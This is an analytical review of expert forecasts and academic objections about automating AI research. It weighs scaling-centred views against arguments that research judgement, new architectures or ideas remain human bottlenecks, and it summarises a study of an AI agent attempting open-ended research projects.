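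*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the largest and most recent set of interviews, conducted with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Seventeen described roughly the same route, in which AI systems get better at programming, then work more independently and eventually make discoveries. One researcher at a frontier company stated the labour claim almost exactly, saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

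Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. This is the best direct evidence that lab staff lean towards the scaling-centred view, but it isn't strong. The team invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and used Claude, an AI system, to sort the transcripts by whether the participant saw a clear path or major obstacles.

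Field and colleagues also found that 15 of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. So at least some of the optimists had thought about judgement and still expected full automation. Two of the 25 said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce ideas in bulk.

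### Surveys beyond the labs

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. Respondents could choose their topics, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of a self-selected group smaller than the full 475.

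Many of these respondents may reject Sutton's lesson as well as the scaling forecast. About 62% thought symbolic techniques, which rely on explicit rules and logic, would have to supply at least half of what a system needs for human-level reasoning. They answered before March 2025, and much has happened since that might have changed their minds.

The AAAI question also differs from the question of whether AI research can be automated. A person can doubt that scaled-up language models will ever amount to general intelligence and still expect them to take over most of the engineering, and perhaps even to find whatever idea is missing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a stronger scepticism, in which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. Only this stronger view gives much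 reason to doubt that AI research can be automated, and the 76% figure doesn't show how many respondents hold it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters" with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is some evidence against a simple split between industry and academia, though industry professionals in general may not think like researchers at a frontier lab.

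The panel's fourth round, in November and December 2025, covered AI speeding up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published the results. Lab forecasts looked extreme partly because they were compared with forecasts that were too low, at least about coding.

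### Lambert's explanation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had often been surprised to hear top industry researchers say that AI would be better than them at their own jobs within a few years. He doubted it without quite knowing why. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, October 2026), written after a week in San Francisco, he suggests that these researchers see models improving enormously at the infrastructure and engineering parts of their job and expect the rest to follow.

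Lambert fully accepts the part about engineering. He expects models to be superhuman at programming large groups of graphics chips within a few years, because much of this work is easy to check. Engineers can measure whether a change to the training code processes more tokens per second on each chip, or whether a change to the serving code lowers the cost of an answer. They have also already divided these problems into well-understood parts. Companies often cut the cost of serving a model by 10 to 30% after announcing its price, and Lambert expects agents to keep cutting it until the software nears the limits of the hardware. He sees similar easy gains in the practice environments that labs buy for reinforcement learning, many of which researchers privately consider poor.

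Lambert doubts that easier engineering changes the nature of the models. It makes new designs much easier to try, but someone still needs a design worth trying. He expects much of the near-term progress to come from running current tools on more compute, and less from a big jump in models' research ability. He also thinks AI was more of a research field before deep learning took off, and then came to reward people who could build their ideas into complicated infrastructure. If agents take over the infrastructure, he expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution.

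Lambert's explanation fits what Owen heard. If engineering takes up most of a researcher's week, a researcher who sees it automated could easily feel that the whole job is disappearing. But Lambert is giving his impression from conversations, and he doesn't quote the researchers or report their reasoning. His explanation also can't apply to every optimist, because many of them, including Clark, draw the distinction he thinks they are missing.

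Lambert is also closer to the labs than his title suggests. He thinks it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029, while Clark's date is the end of 2028. Choosing architectures and data is more than engineering by most definitions. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether automated research can get beyond the current class of models.

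### Other reasons to expect automation early

Lab researchers may simply know more than outsiders. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that lab researchers often start using new models before the public can, so outsiders are often judging the trend from an older system. The report followed a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Earlier access could explain a gap of some months between the two groups' forecasts, but the gap should close whenever a company releases the model. It could grow if the labs stopped releasing their best systems. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

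Daily use of coding agents probably matters more. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years ago, and the sceptical arguments of the time that "just turned out to be false". At the CSET workshop, a highly successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A lab employee had used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models. This is real evidence, but nearly all of it is about engineering, and the researcher's time savings were only on well-chosen tasks. Toner and colleagues add that such impressions are sometimes misleading, and cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. Lambert's explanation also starts from researchers' daily use of these tools, but adds that they infer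 too much from it.

Academics most readily attribute the forecasts to money. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* only days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

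Incentives like these may well affect what executives say in public, but they explain less convincingly what researchers say anonymously. Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations that heavy use of AI tools inside the labs is "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". Academics have incentives too. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who bring up an intelligence explosion at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

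Finally, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. This seems very plausible, but belief in scaling could still explain the forecasts, since people may have joined OpenAI or Anthropic because they already held that belief. Agreement among lab staff is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed may never have applied.

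Former lab researchers provide weak evidence on whether selection explains these views. They went through the same selection as current lab researchers, but they no longer have access to the unreleased models and may have less money at stake. Field and colleagues found that current lab researchers mostly thought the path to automated research was clear, while former ones had mixed views. If selection explained everything, the two groups should have similar views. However, there were only four former lab researchers, and people who lose faith in the path have a reason to leave.

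### Exceptions on both sides

Many people don't hold the view you would expect from where they work. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said in early 2025 that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. McGrew ran research at OpenAI and still expects the remaining work to be hard. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that others have an all-or-nothing picture of self-improving AI, but that it seems "much more gradual" to him. Working at an AI company also doesn't seem to be enough to produce the belief. A professor from China described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and making money, and said people there mostly dismiss an intelligence explosion.

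A professor gave one of the clearest statements of the scaling-centred view in these interviews. He expected AI to carry out a "humongous search" through all the choices that go into building a model. He thought that, with enough compute and effort, this search could begin to automate what AI researchers do now, and he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Some of the most eminent academics also take the prospect seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among its co-authors, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton. Co-writing a paper on that question does not commit them to a date or to the belief that research is mostly engineering.

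### Whether belief in scaling drives the forecasts

No published study appears to have measured belief in scaling and forecasts of automated AI research in the same people and compared the two. Field and colleagues came fairly close, because they asked each person about the path to automation and what might block it, but they did not compare beliefs about scaling with predicted dates. The expert panel's eighth round may be closer still, because Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers both the panel's AGI timelines and the factors its members think will enable or block AGI. But those timelines don't give dates for automated AI research, which many people expect to come before AGI.

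The claim that the bitter lesson explains early lab forecasts therefore rests on the reasons people give in essays and interviews. Those reasons are some evidence. Clark, for example, explicitly bases his case for automation on the rarity of big ideas, and there is little reason to think he is hiding his real grounds. But people sometimes defend a conclusion with reasons other than the ones that led them to it. A researcher who was persuaded by a coding agent's performance might cite scaling laws instead.

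Forethought's interviews give two reasons to doubt that this view and researchers' forecasts are closely linked. First, most of the five researchers agreed that compute was the main constraint, yet their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20 times. Second, one of them expected a paradigm shift as large as the transformer within three to ten years. That should make automation matter less if ideas are the bottleneck, but this researcher thought it would matter more, because a huge AI workforce would greatly speed up the exploration prompted by such a shift. A researcher can therefore believe that progress depends on big ideas and still forecast rapid progress, if they expect AI to come up with those ideas.

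The CSET workshop suggests that forecasts depend on a fuller picture of how research works. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures, and found that people often talked past each other because they had different ones in mind:

- AI automates a growing share of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI automates a growing share of the work, but each advance takes so much more compute or effort that progress levels off early.
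- AI automates some tasks, such as coding, and the tasks it can't do hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- AI automates some tasks, and people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

The scaling-centred view alone doesn't rule out any of these. It leads naturally to the first when combined with the labour claim. Someone who cares only about compute could easily end up with the second. Lambert's position is somewhere between the third and the fourth, since he expects engineering to be very fast and ideas to become more valuable.

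New evidence may not change which picture people accept. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, the first group can answer that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. They could say the same about the evaluator METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks.

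How labs use their resources might be a better guide to what they believe. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute a company gives to experiments designed by AI systems with how much it gives to those designed by people, as a sign of how far its leaders trust the systems' research taste. They also suggest watching hiring. A company that laid off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists would be betting that AI will soon automate engineering but not judgement.

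## Academic objections to the claim that compute drives progress

Many people who expect humans to keep supplying the judgement in AI research still accept that compute and engineering have contributed most to AI progress. Some academics reject that claim also. They argue that much of the progress came from people's ideas about structure, data and training, and some think the next large advance will need a different kind of system. If so, years of automated engineering could go into refining a kind of model that something better will replace.

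### Where the human ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Brooks thinks that learning systems still need human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network and the training regime, and when they label a huge set of images, they put their own knowledge into the labels. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. He wants researchers to compare the total resources each approach uses, including human ingenuity and energy.

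Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, which Sutton had cited in support of his own argument. A layer that turns a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels into a map of the same size, showing where some pattern appears, would need 100 million weights (10,000 × 10,000) if each point on the map had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 filter needs nine, because it uses the same nine everywhere. The network learns those nine weights from data, but people decided that nearby pixels matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Brooks thought that making a network learn the second of these for itself would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

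A team at Google soon tried something close to this. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other, with no rule that neighbours matter more. After training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, it did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks. This changed when it was trained on 14 to 300 million images, and the team concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", a line quoted in *"Big data" refers to situations with so much training data you can get away with weak priors*. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learning system starts with before it sees any data. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, treats the result as proof that scale can replace such assumptions. Dropping the assumption did take far more data, as Brooks might have expected, but Google had it. People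 also still chose the patches and the transformer, so his general point holds even though his best example no longer supports it.

Shimon Whiteson of Oxford University went further than Brooks, in a thread that Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI research?* (2019) quotes at length. He described the history of AI as one of successfully building in human knowledge. Researchers did this with a conventional strategy, which was to "try many things and discard the 99% that fail". He considers the remaining 1%, which includes convolution, as crucial as the compute. The strategy has not changed much, as *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) still describes choosing an architecture for a given dataset as largely trial and error.

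Whiteson rejects Sutton's reading of history, but his own reading is rather encouraging for automation, since AI systems can also try many things and discard the failures. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of its 700 experiments, but those 20 were small improvements to a known recipe. They give little reason to think that the same kind of search would discover something like convolution.

The blogger Beren (2020) argues in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* that most advances came from inventing structures that could make use of more compute, an objection Sutton might partly accept. No amount of compute available at the time would have let the plain networks of the 1990s classify ImageNet, and simple recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, did far worse than transformers even with substantially more compute and data. If Beren is right, compute and ideas multiply each other's effects,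 so it makes little sense to ask which of the two drove progress.

### Models, data and extrapolation

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also replied to Sutton in 2019. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) quotes his main objection: "The trouble starts when we need to extrapolate." A system interpolates when a new case lies among the examples it has seen, and extrapolates when the case lies outside them. Enough data can turn a problem into one of interpolation, but scientists often want to go beyond their data. Around the turn of the twentieth century, physicists developed theories that engineers extrapolated, over decades, into technologies such as the smartphone.

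*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) draws on Welling for the idea that built-in structure is "training data in disguise". A good assumption reduces the amount of data needed, and a developer without one can compensate with more data. Sutskever has used nearly the same phrase to argue for scaling. Yan (2025), in *Bias is the Absence of Data*, quotes him as saying that most methods add nothing at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise", so their benefit vanishes once real data is plentiful. The two sides therefore largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether there will be enough data. The 2020 paper suggests that some assumptions may be worth exponentially more data, in which case no company could obtain enough data to replace them.

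Experiments on building symmetry into neural networks have given mixed results. A network is rotationally equivariant if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Designers can guarantee this through the architecture or let the network learn it. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) reports that networks without built-in symmetry matched the data efficiency of those with it when trained on transformed copies of the data. But the networks with built-in symmetry still used compute more efficiently at every compute budget tested. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites recent work suggesting that exact symmetries may hinder networks as data grows, and considers any blanket rule about using them unhelpful.

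Welling's objection bears on automated research more directly than Brooks's does. A new paradigm lies outside the published record almost by definition, so a system that could only interpolate between known methods would not propose one. Amodei would presumably answer that training on a broad enough range of tasks leaves less and less outside what the system has learned. A research agent can also run experiments and learn from the results, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from the literature alone.

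### Hardware and the ideas that win

*The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) gives a different reason to distrust the historical record. Hooker, then at Google Brain, says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the parts by the end of the 1980s, including convolutional layers and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. But the processors of the time handled instructions one after another and moved data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which made them slow at multiplying the large grids of numbers that take up most of a neural network's computation. Rule-based AI had languages that suited it, LISP and Prolog, and Hooker suspects that this contributed to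 its long popularity. Later, researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips, which were designed for video games and do many simple operations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This complicates Sutton's history, because the method that wins as computation grows may be the one that suits the hardware companies happen to sell. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their poor handling of rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators that AI researchers use. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if its intended use lasts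 more than three years, so chipmakers optimise for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about chips built around transformers, which could lock the field into one class of model and leave others that might be better in the long run without efficient hardware.

A supporter of scaling can answer that the hardware lottery delayed neural networks but didn't stop them, which is consistent with Sutton's word "ultimately". Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

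An automated researcher that tests a thousand ideas on graphics chips would have the same problem, because it would tend to reject the ones that run badly on those chips. But unusual designs are slow partly because nobody has written good low-level code for them, and Lambert expects AI to do this kind of work superbly within a few years. Automated engineering might therefore make unusual designs much easier to try, unless they need a new chip.

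### Whether compute buys less than it did

In a later essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the link between compute and performance is weakening. She made the case again in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Her best-known evidence is a set of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B has only 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B but outperforms it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years, and a growing number of large models scored below the best small ones.

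These comparisons count parameters, not compute. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The comparison still supports Hooker's argument, however. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.93 for Falcon and 2.02 for Llama, so Falcon should have performed better if both developers had used equally good data and methods. Llama performed better instead, so something other than compute more than made up the difference.

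Hooker credits better data and training techniques, such as removing duplicates from the training text, fine-tuning models to follow instructions and getting them to reason step by step. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. This complicates her case, because somebody has to train the larger model first. Developers can also apply most of these improvements to big models, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version. Hooker has good evidence that methods matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence that more compute has stopped helping a developer who already has the best methods.

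Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict the loss, but she describes the results for practical tasks as "murky or inconsistent", as quoted in Philipp Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports one exception, a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters during training. It used eight times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the scaling curves, and its loss and benchmark scores were both close to what the curves predicted. The same experiment supports another of Hooker's claims, that architecture determines how much a model gains from each unit of compute, because the growing network's advantage over an ordinary one increased with scale.

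Hooker also thinks today's architecture limits what scaling can achieve. Training reduces the average error, so networks learn common patterns early and then need a lot of extra capacity to learn rare ones. They also tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In 2024 she saw many signs that the next significant gain in efficiency would require "an entirely different architecture". *On the Slow Death of Scaling* puts more weight on compute used to answer queries, on synthetic data (training data that models generate) and on better interfaces between people and AI. The first of these is still compute, so companies that use more of it per answer are still scaling, though they have moved some of their spending from training models to running them.

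Her account of the recent past supports the case for automation more than her forecast does. Cleaning data and tuning the later stages of training produce gains that a lab can measure quickly, and AI systems are already good at such work. An entirely different architecture would be much harder to reach in small measured steps.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of his lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", a remark Anna Rogers (2026) quotes in her slides for a talk on the subject. People had already done the thinking recorded in the text, and a model trained to predict it learns what a person would write next. Sutton prefers agents that act, see what happens and adjust, and he expects them to overtake language models eventually.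 Internet text would then have been very useful at first and later a hindrance, like Deep Blue's chess features but on a much larger scale.

Sutton restated this view in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

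The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* sets out the evidence on whether synthetic data degrades models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and their co-authors found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when it accumulates alongside the human data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. So labs can use synthetic data without ruining their models. Sutton's more fundamental objection, that such data is second-hand, doesn't depend on whether it degrades models.

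The labs have a better reply: they have partly taken Sutton's advice. Since o1 in 2024, they have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning. A model that practises mathematics or programming for rewards learns from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero did. But it starts from human text, and people still set most of the tasks and tests. It also normally stops learning when the company releases it, whereas Sutton wants the learning never to stop.

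If continual learning needs a new algorithm, AI engineers who build more practice environments for today's models won't necessarily find it. They would be improving an approach because the improvements come quickly, which is what Sutton accused the chess programmers of doing. But AI research is unusually well suited to learning from experience, because every training run produces a result, so a lab that wanted to try Sutton's kind of agent might well start there.

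### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts are harder for believers in scaling to dismiss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) names him and Amodei among those who credited scaling laws with the rapid progress of recent years. *Is AI progress slowing down?* reports that in late 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Dubach quotes him as saying in November 2025, "We need to go back to the age of research". By then he placed the age of scaling between about 2020 and 2025 instead of in the 2010s.

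Part of Sutskever's argument is that companies preferred pre-training to research because it carried little risk. More compute and more text reliably produced a better model, and research offers no such guarantee. But the supply of text is finite, and when it runs short, someone has to work out what to scale next. Sutskever told Reuters that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," but he didn't say that compute had stopped mattering.

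*Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024) describes a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, in which scores on a technical benchmark rose both with more training and with more time to think. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly told an audience that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Brown also said that nobody was likely to train models costing trillions of dollars and that "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down". Longer thinking also costs the company money every time someone uses the model.

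This episode supports both sides. Somebody had to discover that reasoning was worth scaling, which is Sutskever's point. But once OpenAI had the idea, it used compute and engineering to get from o1 to o3 quickly. An age of research could be short if engineers can spend years developing one good idea. Automating engineering would shorten that work, and the field would then spend a larger share of its time waiting for the next idea, unless AI systems could supply that too.

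Sutskever also has a stake in this debate. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a startup with far less compute than the largest labs, and investors are more likely to back it if they think ideas matter more than compute.

### LeCun's case for a different architecture

LeCun thinks the field needs a different design as well as new training ideas. He has long argued that text captures little of the world, and that a child learns far more about how objects behave by watching and touching them than a model can learn by reading. He proposes a system that learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would change. It would predict an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel or word, because most details are unpredictable and don't matter. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this approach.

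He has also made a mathematical objection to systems that write one token after another. Suppose each token has a small chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then:

(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of error (e), an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. On this argument, a larger model might lower e, but it would still fail once tasks became long enough.

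The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are fatal has not held up well. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and backtrack, and an agent that runs its own code can see when it fails. When Clark wrote his essay, models were already completing 12-hour software tasks half the time. If such a task required, say, 100,000 tokens, the formula would allow only about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. Models certainly make more mistakes than that, but they recover from most of them.

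LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger, and it might well matter for robots. It matters less for AI research, where almost everything a researcher handles is text, code or numbers, so a system that is very bad at judging whether a glass is about to fall off a table could still run excellent training experiments.

Even if LeCun is right and his kind of system is the future, today's automated engineers would still be useful. His team also has to prepare data, write code for graphics chips and debug training runs, and a coding agent can help with these jobs whatever the architecture. The greater danger is that companies will assign nearly all of their automated engineers to transformers, because that is where the next measurable gain is. Someone has to choose a different direction, as OpenAI did when it bet on scaling.

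### Predictions of a plateau

Critics who specified when progress would slow have mostly done badly. According to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and argued in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the first claim and o1-preview five months after the second. In December 2025, Shukla wrote in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* that compute was growing 10 to 100 times "while accuracy barely moves". The results of 2026 contradicted this. They include the 12-hour software tasks, the conjecture that an AI system proved, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks. *Is AI progress slowing down?* had called it premature to declare model scaling dead, and that judgement has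 held up much better.

The critics were right that returns diminish, as the scaling laws imply, but they wrongly concluded that ability would level off. A small drop in loss can make a large practical difference, and developers found other things to scale.

Katherine Bailey raised a subtler doubt in 2019, which Dynamically Typed also quotes. Researchers need well-defined measures of progress, and she suspected that any problem defined well enough to measure would turn out to be solvable without real intelligence. Many people will find this unfair, because it lets a sceptic discount every success. Her suspicion fits the fact that AI has advanced fastest where a machine can check the answer. But machines can also check the answers in much of AI research, so a system might automate much of that research without what Bailey would consider real intelligence.

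Marcus now makes a narrower claim, about "pure" language models. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he counts LeCun, Sutton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as people who have come round to his criticism. The leading systems of 2026 are not pure language models, because labs also train them through trial and error and let them run code. Dubach points out that a code interpreter is a classical symbolic tool of the sort that critics of deep learning had asked for. Marcus can fairly say that the labs had to change their methods, but they kept large neural networks at the centre and spent more on compute, and much of the work of adding tools and practice environments was engineering.

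## The objection that research judgement is a separate skill

Some critics accept that scaling works and that AI systems are becoming excellent engineers, but deny that this will make the systems good researchers. Lambert is one, as are Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and the rest of a team led from Princeton University. Their paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argues that an agent can improve a known metric step by step, but can't use such a metric to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question or when to start again. If this is right, a lab could automate every engineering task on Epoch AI's list and still need people to make those decisions.

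*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research judgement into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system could be good at one of these and bad at another, so the objection may hold for only some of them.

### Why judgement may be hard to train

When labs train models to program, tests usually show within seconds or minutes whether an attempt has worked. Decisions about what to research produce much worse feedback. Results may take months, a good choice can fail because of bad luck or a bug, and nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out.

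A rough calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose one researcher picks projects that succeed 30% of the time and another picks projects that succeed 20% of the time. The difference is big, since the first gets 50% more successes from the same budget. But an observer would have to follow about 290 projects by each researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. If each project took 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) at $2.50 an hour, the comparison would cost more than $4 million. A leading lab could easily afford that once, but training a model takes many such comparisons.

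It is also hard to say which projects succeeded. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Ratings of untried ideas can also mislead. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study in which ideas from language models scored higher for novelty than ideas from expert researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. Training a model on the original ratings would have taught it to produce ideas that sound good.

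Models also learn from a one-sided record, because researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents log every dead end by default, and that labs could train later agents on these logs. So this obstacle should shrink as labs automate more experiments, even if people still make all the important decisions.

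### What better judgement saves

Good judgement saves compute. If one in twenty plausible ideas works, a lab that picks at random needs twenty experiments on average to find a good one. A researcher whose hunches are right one time in five needs only five, and so finds four times as many good ideas with the same chips. This matters a great deal when one test occupies thousands of chips for a week, but hardly at all when experiments are so small that an agent can run 700 of them in two days, as Karpathy's did.

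Jaffe and Sherburn turn this into a measurement, which they call the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute an expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Both run one experiment at a time on a single chip, so the model finishes in half the time. This doesn't imply that the model could match the expert's time with half the hardware, because a larger cluster allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results.

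Forecasts are very sensitive to how fast this number grows. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate into the AI Futures Model, a published model of AI timelines, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the parts of judgement they didn't measure improve equally fast.

### Research without a score

Benchmarks rarely test the kind of decisions the Princeton-led team means. The team considers MLS-Bench the closest of the automatically scored ones, because agents have to improve the methods inside known machine learning systems, but it limits what they may change. In other tests, models rank finished papers, which is easier to score but doesn't require them to run a project.

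The team therefore gave an AI agent the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade its work. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control these by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

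The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a framework called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own model usage, graphics chips for experiments and full web access. The authors gave its papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The engineering went better than expected. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing. When the team surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Most also expected, correctly, that the papers would fall short for lack of creativity and judgement.

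The graders thought the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but it then chose its next steps badly. In the personality project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm could use the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the other, thought the agent replaced each idea it gave up on with a smaller and duller one.

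The agent also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human graders later made. Its own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft. The agent responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and finished both projects with more than half its model budget unspent. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, labs could train models to satisfy them, which would supply the missing score. These projects don't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

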